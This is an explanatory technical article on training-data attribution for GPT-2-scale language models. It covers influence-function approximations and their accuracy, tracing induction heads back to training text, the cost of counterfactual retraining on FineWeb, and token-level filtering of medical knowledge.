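A model with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it predicts that a web page has $a$ photos if it is about food, $b$ if it is about Poland, and $a+b$ if it is about Polish food. The loss is half the squared error. Of the ten training pages, eight are about food and have 3 photos on average, and two are about Poland and have 0 and 2 photos. The best fit is $a = 3$ and $b = 1$.

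The query is a page about Polish food with 5 photos. The model predicts 4, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is $(-1,-1)$. Since eight of the ten pages depend only on $a$ and the other two only on $b$, the Hessian and its inverse are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two training pages to compare are a food page with 5 photos, whose gradient is $(-2, 0)$, and the Poland page with 2 photos, whose gradient is $(0,-1)$.

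| Page removed | Product of gradients | Influence score | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food page, 5 photos | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Poland page, 2 photos | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Ranking by the gradients alone puts the food page first. Including the inverse Hessian correctly reverses the order, because seven other food pages constrain $a$ but only one other page constrains $b$. However, the formula underestimates the effect of removing the Poland page, because it uses the curvature with that page still in the data, and removing the page halves the curvature for $b$. So even in a model where the derivation is valid, the estimate can be far too low for a document with few others like it.

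### What stands in for the Hessian

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries and would take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. That is too large to store in practice, let alone invert, so Sindlinger and colleagues compared three substitutes.

All three start by compressing the gradients. Each weight matrix has a gradient of the same shape, and multiplying that gradient on both sides by random matrices of +1s and –1s shrinks it to 64 by 64. On average, this preserves the products between gradients up to a constant factor. The researchers then scale each example's gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with enormous gradients don't rank at the top for every output. The score lies between –1 and 1 and is useful for ranking, but it no longer predicts the change in loss.

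GradSim replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which is the same as leaving it out. It ranks documents by how closely their gradients align with the query's. It takes the least compute of the methods but, as the photo example suggests, doesn't account for how much other text supports the same parameters.

TrackStar uses the average product of each compressed gradient $\hat g$ with itself:

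$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat g_i\,\hat g_i^\top$$

Directions in which many training examples have large gradients then count for less. TrackStar also mixes in the same statistic for the queries, which reduces the weight of what they have in common. If every query has the form "The capital of X is", the method should then be less likely to return pages that share only the sentence pattern.

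K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closest to the true Hessian. It treats each weight matrix separately. At one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. K-FAC treats $a$ and $s$ as independent, and approximates the curvature for the layer by combining two much smaller matrices:

$$F \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

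In GPT-2 small, one matrix in each layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Its full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, whereas $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million. EK-FAC adds another pass over the data to correct the scale of each direction. In a small comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between EK-FAC and K-FAC scores, so they used K-FAC, the simpler method.

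### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but a GPT-2 reproduction stops after a set number of steps, when more training would still lower the loss. In some directions, the loss may be flat or curve downwards. A flat direction makes the Hessian impossible to invert, and a downward curve can make a helpful document appear harmful. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, earlier work showed that such remedies make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving an example out.

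That effect may also be too small to observe. Repeat runs of the speedrun code typically vary by about 0.0015 in final loss, and one document among 15 million would almost always change the loss by far less. Comparing a model trained with the document to one trained without it would mostly measure random variation between runs.

Duplicates cause a different problem. If 50 pages state an obscure fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, while removing all 50 may erase the fact. Adding up the 50 individual effects would then underestimate the effect of the group. Each page can therefore correctly get a low influence score even though the model learned the fact from those pages.

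The formula also ignores the order of training and the optimiser. Trajectory-based methods follow the sequence of training updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that even these methods usually treat the optimiser as plain gradient descent, although most language models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. They continued training GPT-2 on WikiText-2, dropped an example from one training step, and measured the effect at the end of training. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate, and from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest. Their analysis also shows that errors accumulate with every later step, and a full pretraining run has many more steps than a short run on WikiText.

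In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy the approximations lose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times, and compared the resulting losses on 50 queries with the losses predicted by summing each method's scores.

| Method | How it works | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments | 0.39 |
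| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's result suggests that most of the error in the other methods comes from their approximations, because the effects were highly predictable in this setting. The setting is favorable, though, because fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already works. A method with a low score could still be useful for finding sources, since it could rank the few most important documents correctly while putting thousands of unimportant ones in the wrong order.

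### Taking the evidence out and training again

Testing influence functions on pretraining data requires queries whose true sources are known. To create such queries, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on a corpus that contained it and another on the same corpus after removing the sentences that had it. If only the first model got a query right, they took the removed sentences to be the source. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the influence function came from the removed set, a measure called precision@10.

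They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models with up to 1.3 billion training tokens had the size of GPT-2 small, and larger training sets went with GPT-2 medium. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability:

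- existential "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
- reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"
- wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken a lot of compute, so they sampled 5 million sentences, keeping the proportion with the property the same as in the full corpus. The results below are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

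| Property | Accuracy before and after filtering | Queries that depended on it | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The last three columns give precision@10. K-FAC was best on every property. But except for existential "there", about half or more of the sentences it returned came from outside the removed set. Many of these were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun, and the filter had not removed such sentences.

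The filters were imperfect too. In a hand-checked sample for wh-islands, only 62% of the sentences the filter picked out contained the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that contained it. An influence method that found exactly the right sentences would therefore have scored well below 100% when judged against that filter.

BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision, matched the best influence method on wh-islands, and did worse on the other two properties. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used a list of words such as "himself" to decide which sentences to remove. Once the words shared by "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" cancel out, BM25 searches for almost the same words as the filter.

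An investigator may have only the model's output, with no matching incorrect sentence. Ranking documents by their influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as using both sentences for existential "there" and wh-islands, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. To find out why a model wrote "himself", it is therefore better to compare it with "herself" than to measure influence on "himself" alone.

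### Facts are harder to trace

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each relation has three question templates and 5 to 60 possible answers, and the model had to rank the right answer first in all three templates. Only 601 of the relations had at least ten sentences naming both entities in the 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, so the team also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 relations did.

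The researchers removed every sentence from each corpus that named both entities of a fact the model had learned. If an entity occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the supported facts, and a new model trained on the filtered corpus still got 398 of them (60%) right. It may have guessed from how common the possible answers were, or used sentences that the filter missed. Either way, there was no longer a clear set of sentences that an attribution method should find.

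That left 261 facts that seemed to depend on the removed text. But the filtered model also got 158 facts right that the original model had got wrong. Some of these gains came from removing a competing answer, such as "Warsaw", which had competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Others may be random differences between the two training runs, which would also account for some of the 261 losses. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed for each training set, so their results can't separate random differences from the effects of filtering. This problem can be large. In the models trained on 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives reversed 276 correct answers but corrected 312 wrong ones.

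Precision@10 for facts was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. These figures are far above chance. The team removed an average of a few thousand sentences per learned fact from Wikipedia, so ten sentences drawn at random from a pool of over 5 million would almost never include one. Still, most of the top ten sentences would not state the fact.

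On Wikipedia, K-FAC's top ten consisted largely of sentences that named one entity:

| Type of sentence | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| Names only one of the fact's two entities | 66% |
| Names both entities | 19% |
| Fragment without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |

The categories overlap because most of the fragments also name an entity. Fragments probably rank so high because the gradients are scaled to equal length. In a four-word text, a mention of Buenos Aires contributes most of the gradient, and scaling gives that text as much weight as a long sentence. Other highly ranked sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country, or with none.

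Some of the one-entity sentences may have contributed to the output and shouldn't be counted as errors, because a model that has read "Warsaw" thousands of times is more likely to give it as an answer to any question about a city. The scoring was also stricter than the filtering. It counted only sentences with both entities as correct, but for rarer entities the team had treated one-entity sentences as evidence and removed them. The low precision therefore partly reflects how spread out the sources of a fact are, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to find the page from which the model learned about Warsaw in the top ten results.

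BM25 scored below the influence methods on facts in this test, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Warsaw is in Germany" from the score for "Warsaw is in Poland" cancels "Warsaw", so BM25 ends up favoring pages that mention Poland but not Germany. It did much better when the researchers ranked pages by the correct sentence alone. Chang and colleagues, whose earlier work Sindlinger and colleagues review, found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving text that states a fact.

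### Repetition, distractors and confident predictions

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts to avoid uncertainty about their sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model about 30 times the size of GPT-2 small, on documents about made-up functions. For example, a tutorial-style document might explain that the function f7 always returns v7. Both names were new tokens, so the model couldn't have known the answer before fine-tuning. For a second task, they taught it made-up rules for sorting objects into two queues.

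The researchers then varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the top $N$ results. Recall on the function task fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Most of the other gradient-based methods did badly even with few documents.

They also added distractors, single lines worded like the test question but about a different function, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". This reduced TRAK's recall to zero for every number of documents and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 stayed strong throughout because each fact had distinctive words. Its advantage would be smaller on FineWeb, where thousands of pages can mention both Poland and Warsaw without saying that Warsaw is the capital.

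Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training loss. They compared cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for a token with probability $p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and showed that the two gradients differ only in size:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If a training page makes it obvious that the next word is "Warsaw", the model might give that word a probability of 0.99, and cross-entropy then multiplies the token's gradient by 0.01. If the next sentence contains an unusual adjective with a probability of 0.01, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.99. The gradient for the whole page therefore reflects the adjective more than the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital. Averaging over all the tokens in the document dilutes the useful ones further.

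They therefore computed the gradients with negative log-odds as the loss and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and distractors, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top tokens raised this to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. On average over all settings, the two changes together improved recall by between 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) and 72 (for the product of gradients).

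Recall only measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, so the team also tested causation on an existing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts dropped. When they removed the most documents, switching the loss to negative log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Negative log-odds and top-token scoring together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Top-token scoring made little difference on this benchmark, which suggests that changing the loss is the more reliable of the two.

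These results come from fine-tuning on a small set of documents with one-token answers, and the benefit may be smaller in a FineWeb reproduction. The correction matters most for tokens that the model predicts with high probability, and GPT-2 small makes such predictions less often than a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 50 documents that state the same fact. But the change is easy to try, and it should help most on pages that repeat a well-known fact.

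### Scoring a 10-billion-token FineWeb sample

None of these experiments used FineWeb, but a researcher could run one on it with Bergson, an open-source library from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson for their study. It works with models in Hugging Face's format, so the researcher would first convert the llm.c checkpoint.

Bergson can compute the compressed gradient of every training sequence once and save it to disk, so the researcher can look up new queries quickly. It can also stream through the training text with a fixed set of queries and save only the scores. Streaming needs little storage and no compression, but a new query requires another pass over the data.

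GPT-2 small has 48 weight matrices apart from the embeddings. If the gradient for each matrix is projected to 64 by 64 numbers, each training sequence requires 196,608 numbers, or about 390 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The 10-billion-token sample contains about 9.8 million sequences of 1,024 tokens, so storing the gradients for all of them would take about 3.8 terabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that keeps one bit per number, which would reduce this to about 240 gigabytes at the same projection size.

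Computing the gradients takes about as much work as training on the text once. The llm.c run took 12 GPU-hours, and TrackStar and K-FAC each need two passes, one to estimate the curvature and one to compute the scores, so either method would take at least about 24 GPU-hours, or 40 dollars at the price of the original run. The real cost would be higher because the software has to compute and compress a separate gradient for every sequence. Quirke and colleagues tested how fast Bergson collects gradients on only 10 million tokens, a thousandth of the sample, so a trial on one shard would be a sensible way to estimate the rest.

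MAGIC would be far more accurate if its results for fine-tuning carried over, but it requires retraining the model in Bergson's own trainer. The number of states that Bergson's faster version saves grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 19,073 steps, that is about 140 states, or 200 gigabytes including the optimiser's averages. Each query then needs its own backward pass through the whole run. This could be worthwhile for one important question, but not for several hundred facts.

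Subsampling reduces the computation required and is a reasonable choice for common grammatical patterns. It works badly for rare facts, because a small random sample will contain few of the sequences that support them. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a fixed random sample of 5 million sentences and adding all the sentences that mention the fact. A FineWeb study could do the same with text search, but it would miss any important source that the search terms don't cover.

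Sindlinger and colleagues ranked single sentences, but a 1,024-token sequence from FineWeb may contain parts of several documents. Bergson can score individual tokens, which would show, for example, whether a high score came from an article about Poland or from the recipe after it. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed exact duplicate sentences before training, which cut their corpus from 341 million sentences to 163 million. FineWeb still contains repeated sentences, so it would make sense to group identical passages and add up their scores.

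To test the method before trusting its rankings, a researcher could write 50 documents about an invented town, scatter them through the FineWeb sample, train a model for 20 dollars, and check whether the method finds them. This would apply Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning test to pretraining. If the model didn't learn the facts from 50 documents, the researcher would have to add more.

The corresponding check for real outputs is to remove the highest-ranked text, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after a random removal of the same size. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. Retraining a GPT-2 reproduction with three seeds for each kind of removal would cost about 120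 dollars.

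## Which text formed a part inside the model, and does changing the text change the part?

An influence function can estimate how a training example affects any differentiable function of the model's parameters, including one that measures the behaviour of a single attention head. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads in four small Pythia models back to training text, then retrained the models with that text removed or repeated. This changed how quickly the heads formed, but they still formed. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, so the results may not carry over to FineWeb.

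### From an attention head back to its training text

The method starts with a part of the model and a score that tracks its development. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues take 8 to 20 random tokens and repeat them once. They then measure the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. This score is around 0.1 early in training and rises quickly to 0.4 or 0.5 as the head forms. Tracing the whole training run would take too much computing power, so they trace only the text from around this rise. For Pythia-14M, this is the 1,024,000 training sequences in steps 1,000 to 1,999.

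The attention score shows where the head looks, but not whether it copies what it finds there. The influence calculation therefore uses a separate probe. In "lamp nine river lamp", an induction head should make "nine" more likely as the next word. The probe adds up how much the head's own output raises the score of the correct token:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t r_t \cdot u_{y_t}$$

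Here $M$ is the number of test sequences, $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The model uses the vector $u_{y_t}$ to compute the score of $y_t$.

The last step restricts the calculation to the head's own parameters. In GPT-2 small, a head has four matrices of 768 by 64, or about 197,000 numbers out of 124 million. With the subscript $h$ for these parameters, the influence of a training sequence $z$ is

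$$I(z) = -\nabla_h f(\theta)^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h L(z,\theta)$$

This is the usual influence formula with the probe in place of the loss on a query. The minus sign is there because a higher probe score is better, unlike a higher loss. A positive result means giving $z$ more weight should strengthen the head. Chen and colleagues approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC.

The choice of probe depends on the part being studied. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, the probe is how strongly the head attends to that token in random text. For this probe, the calculation includes only the two matrices that determine attention.

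Restricting the parameters saves a lot of computation but misses indirect effects. An induction head can depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A passage that improved only the previous-token head would also help the induction head, but its score for the induction head would not include this effect. Chen and colleagues left out such paths because including them would make it hard to tell which head a passage had affected.

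### What happened when they changed the text

Chen and colleagues retrained the models with Pythia's original random seeds and data order. To test deletion, they ignored the gradients from the highest-scoring 9.8% of the sequences they had traced for the induction head. To test repetition, they inserted extra copies of high-scoring sequences at a chosen step. Deletion delayed or weakened the heads and repetition made them form sooner, while the same changes to random sequences had almost no effect. According to the paper, they changed at most 10% of the text, but the repetition test on Pythia-160M used 100,000 of 819,200 sequences, or 12%.

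Previous-token heads responded in the same way. For the one in Pythia-160M, the team deleted only 10,000 of 716,800 sequences, about 1.4%.

The text that ranked highest for induction heads was very repetitive. It included XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, PHP code, database rows, and a passage that repeated "Aczg" over and over. In text like this, a model can predict many tokens by copying from earlier in the sequence.

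Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple search for repetition would work as well as choosing sequences by influence. Inserting the sequences with the highest influence had a larger effect than inserting control sequences matched to them on repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy, and subject area. A version of the method that used only the head's attention, without checking what the head copied, also did worse than the full method.

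Chen and colleagues then asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-ranked sequences for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate similar text. Inserting this synthetic text raised the final induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. In Pythia-160M, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, while synthetic text based on that model's own top sequences raised it only to 0.521. They infer that the same patterns drive induction heads in models of different sizes. That is plausible, but the scores have no error bars, and the 0.013 gain from Pythia-160M's own sequences may be no larger than the variation between seeds.

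In the retraining runs, in-context learning also improved when induction heads formed sooner and got worse when they were delayed. In-context learning here means predicting later tokens better because there is more text to refer to. This result is better evidence for a causal link than the earlier observation that the two appear together. However, the added text could also have taught the model to use context in some way that doesn't involve these heads.

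In Pythia-160M, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention, while other heads' scores rose. A researcher who measured only that head might conclude that the model had lost the mechanism, when other heads had partly taken it over.

There is much less evidence for SAE features. Chen and colleagues show examples for two features in Pythia-70M and report no retraining tests for features. For a feature that responds to LaTeX notation, their method returned passages of LaTeX, but searching for text that activates the feature would probably have found similar passages.

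### Why the heads form anyway

The heads eventually reached similar scores after deletion and after repetition. Chen and colleagues found that the top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The remaining 90% therefore accounted for at least half, which was enough to form the head later.

This makes sense because ordinary prose repeats itself too. An article that introduces Dr Zielinska and mentions her six more times gives the model several chances to predict her name by copying, while an XML file may give it hundreds of chances to copy. Removing the XML removes some of the strongest examples, but copying still improves prediction in nearly every long article.

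Chen and colleagues also found that influential sequences were spread evenly through the period they studied. When they replaced the influential sequences at steps 1,400 to 1,500 of Pythia-14M's training with ones from earlier or later, the replacements worked too. The rapid rise in the induction score therefore doesn't seem to come from a burst of unusual text. The researchers attribute the rise to evidence that builds up steadily until the mechanism forms.

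In an even harsher test, they ignored the gradients from a random 95% of sequences, and the induction score still rose. This is less surprising given that Pythia reads 1,024 sequences per step, so about 51 were left. Its optimiser, Adam, scales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the model can still take steps of roughly normal size with fewer examples. The test shows that a small random sample contains enough repetition to build the head, but it doesn't show that the head needs only 5% as much learning.

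The "cause" of an induction head could therefore mean why it formed when it did or why it formed at all. A set of repetitive files may explain why the head formed at step 1,500 instead of step 1,700. But no small set of documents explains why the model has an induction head at all, because removing any such set would leave plenty of other text in which copying helps prediction. The best candidate for that cause is that words and phrases recur within documents throughout the corpus.

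Other parts of a model may be more sensitive to particular documents than an induction head is. For example, removing the few dozen pages that state a rare fact could erase that fact from the model.

### Would FineWeb's missing markup matter?

FineWeb drops pages that contain curly brackets, which excludes LaTeX commands such as "\mathbf{Top}" and most program code. Much of the text that ranked highest in Pythia should therefore be missing from FineWeb, and induction heads in a GPT-2 trained on FineWeb would have to form from other repeated text. Nobody appears to have tested this inference.

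The curly-bracket rule is only part of the reason, because XML uses angle brackets and can pass it. Text extraction also discards most markup, and the rules on punctuation and duplicated lines would remove many pages that display raw XML or repeat lines. The Pile also includes several kinds of sources besides web pages.

Changing the text could have only a small effect on the part. Penedo and colleagues found that the curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of the tokens in one snapshot, including ordinary prose as well as code. Chen and colleagues deleted a much larger share of text, chosen for its high influence, and the heads still formed.

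FineWeb also has plenty of other repetition. Recipes name the same ingredients in the list and the instructions, and hotel pages repeat the hotel's name. When Chen and colleagues traced induction heads in the larger 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, the top text included lists of television episodes, tables of monthly figures and strings of search keywords. FineWeb's line filters would remove some of these pages, but similar lists inside longer articles could survive.

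A first test would be to trace an induction head in a FineWeb-trained GPT-2 back to its training text and read the few hundred highest-ranked sequences. If the inference is right, these sequences should contain little LaTeX or code and many lists, names and repeated phrases.

A stronger test would put the missing text back. A researcher could run FineWeb's processing code without the curly-bracket rule and recover the pages that only this rule had removed. They could then replace 3% of a FineWeb sample with these pages and train models on both the original and altered samples. If the markup matters, the heads should form after fewer tokens in the models trained on the altered sample. Replacing 10% with LaTeX would have a larger effect, so it would be a useful positive control. If even that changed nothing, the result from Pythia would probably not carry over to this design.

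### How many retraining runs does a test need?

Counterfactual retraining is the most direct check on any attribution, but comparing one run with the text to one without it can't reveal an effect smaller than the variation between seeds. That variation was about 0.0015 in final loss across repeated runs of the speedrun.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $d$ the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the data needs about

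$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs, plus one or two more when $n$ is small. The table gives the number of runs from a standard two-sample t-test, and the total cost of comparing two versions at 20 dollars a run, the price of the llm.c model of May 2024.

| Size of effect | Same effect in final loss | Runs per version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the seed noise | 0.0045 | 4 | $160 |
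| 2 times | 0.003 | 6 | $240 |
| Equal | 0.0015 | 17 | $680 |
| Half | 0.00075 | 64 | $2,560 |

Choosing a measure that should depend strongly on the removed text is more useful than adding runs. Deleting every page about Warsaw would hardly change the loss on general web text, but it could greatly change the loss on sentences about Warsaw. Each measure has its own seed noise. The figure of 0.0015 doesn't show how much the timing of an induction head varies, so a sensible first step is to train six models on the unchanged data with different seeds and measure that variation.

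Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the noise, because each pair of models starts from the same parameters and trains on most of the same text in the same order. How much this helps depends on how quickly the two runs diverge. With only one seed, the pairing still helps, but researchers can't tell whether the effect would appear with other starting parameters.

The researcher also has to decide what replaces the removed text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the mixture of sources are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another. If a run loses 10% of its tokens and nothing replaces them, the model may get worse because it trained on less text. Removing a random 10% in another set of runs controls for this.

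An experiment on induction heads can stop training early. Chen and colleagues studied the first 800 steps of Pythia-160M's training, or about 1.7 billion tokens. The llm.c run would reach the same number of tokens after 3,200 of its 19,073 steps. Stopping at step 5,000 costs about 5 dollars a run and leaves some margin, since the two recipes have different batch sizes and the heads may not form after the same number of tokens. The learning rate should follow the schedule for the full run, so that the shortened runs match its first 5,000 steps.

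Tracing a head in Pythia-160M took 47.3 GPU-hours on A100s, or about 80 dollars at the hourly GPU price of the llm.c run. A full experiment on GPT-2 small might then cost the following.

| Item | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one induction head | – | $80 |
| Train on unchanged data, with influential text removed or repeated, and with random text removed or repeated (six seeds each, to step 5,000) | 30 | $160 |
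| Train to the end with influential text removed and with random text removed (six seeds each) | 12 | $240 |
| Total | 42 | $480 |

This figure leaves out failed runs, storage and the researcher's time. Retraining is still cheap enough that a claim about which text formed a head in GPT-2 small should come with a retraining test.

The strongest induction head may be at layer 5, head 10 in one model and layer 6, head 2 in another trained with a different seed, so a researcher should measure every head in each model and compare the highest score or the sum. SAE features are harder to compare because a dictionary trained on the original model's activations won't generally fit a model with new starting parameters, and a second dictionary can differ from the first by chance. A researcher would need several models, and several SAEs for each, to show that removing text removed a feature.

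### Filtering single tokens out of FineWeb-Edu

Some of the best evidence from FineWeb-Edu comes from a study that filtered most of one subject out of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that have little medical knowledge but retain knowledge of related subjects such as biology. The models have between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and use a modified GPT-2 design that, among other changes, encodes positions differently. They chose FineWeb-Edu because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary FineWeb, which would have left little knowledge to remove.

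One study compared two ways of filtering single tokens with the more common approach of dropping whole documents. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. An article about a hospital's architecture might lose only the names of a few diseases.

Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using about 600 medical features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 against the SAE's labels on FineWeb-Edu text.

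At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than models trained with document filtering. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. By that rule, the model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. Since 22 million is below the smallest size in the main series, the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend beyond the trained models. But the models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam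 questions, so the loss of medical ability appeared on more than one measure.

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the filtered models' activations, but didn't look for individual heads or features that had disappeared. The probes could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, particularly in the larger models. They were worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

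If that is right, a probe for "medical" can work in both models for different reasons. In the unfiltered model it may detect information about medicine, and in the filtered model it may detect words that the model never learned to predict. A researcher who compared only the probes' accuracy would wrongly conclude that filtering had left the representation intact. Testing finer distinctions within medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, is a good safeguard against this mistake.

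Filtering also became much less effective when the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels, even when this increased errors only slightly. Similarly, if a feature for Warsaw remains after retraining, the filter may have missed some references to the city.

Loss masking could test how induction heads form. In a FineWeb-trained GPT-2, a researcher could mask the loss on every token that the model could predict by copying, such as "Zielinska" after the second "Dr" in a text that has already mentioned "Dr Zielinska". The model would still receive all the text as input, but the loss would not directly train it to copy. Comparison runs would mask the same number of equally common tokens in places where copying doesn't help. If induction heads formed equally quickly in both cases, that would be evidence against the explanation based on repetition.

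Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes where a model learns something without changing the text. During training, it blocks some gradients so that chosen text updates only chosen parameters. One could confine the updates from medical text to a small group of neurons and later delete that group. Rathi and Radford mention gradient routing as an alternative to filtering that might work better with imperfect labels, because unlabelled medical text may update the same neurons without being routed there.

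Bilinear MLPs could help with comparing models after retraining. An MLP is the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so for any output direction $u$ its effect has the form

$$u^\top \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^\top B_u\, x$$

The matrix $B_u$ comes directly from the weights, and, ignoring constant terms, its eigenvectors show which input directions matter most for the output $u$. A researcher could compare these eigenvectors in models trained with and without medical text, without first training an SAE on another sample of text. The original GPT-2 has ordinary MLPs, so this comparison would require a modified reproduction.

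Gradient routing and bilinear MLPs can be used with any corpus, so an experiment with either is evidence about FineWeb only if its model was trained on FineWeb.

### What should attribution be judged by?

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should help developers choose training data for new models. A ranking of documents applies to the model it was computed for, but if researchers can work out which property made the top documents useful, they can look for that property in other corpora without running the attribution again. The test is whether the resulting rule beats methods that need fewer resources, such as a quality classifier, when both have the same total budget, including the resources used to discover the rule.

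They separate five questions that a single influence score can't answer together.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which text contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated target | Whether more of that text would help now |
| What property explains it? | Reading the text and checking rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Data that played no part in forming it | What happens if one changes the training data |
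| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison, including side effects | Why it helped |
| How does the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account of the mechanism | Which data would be best for another model |

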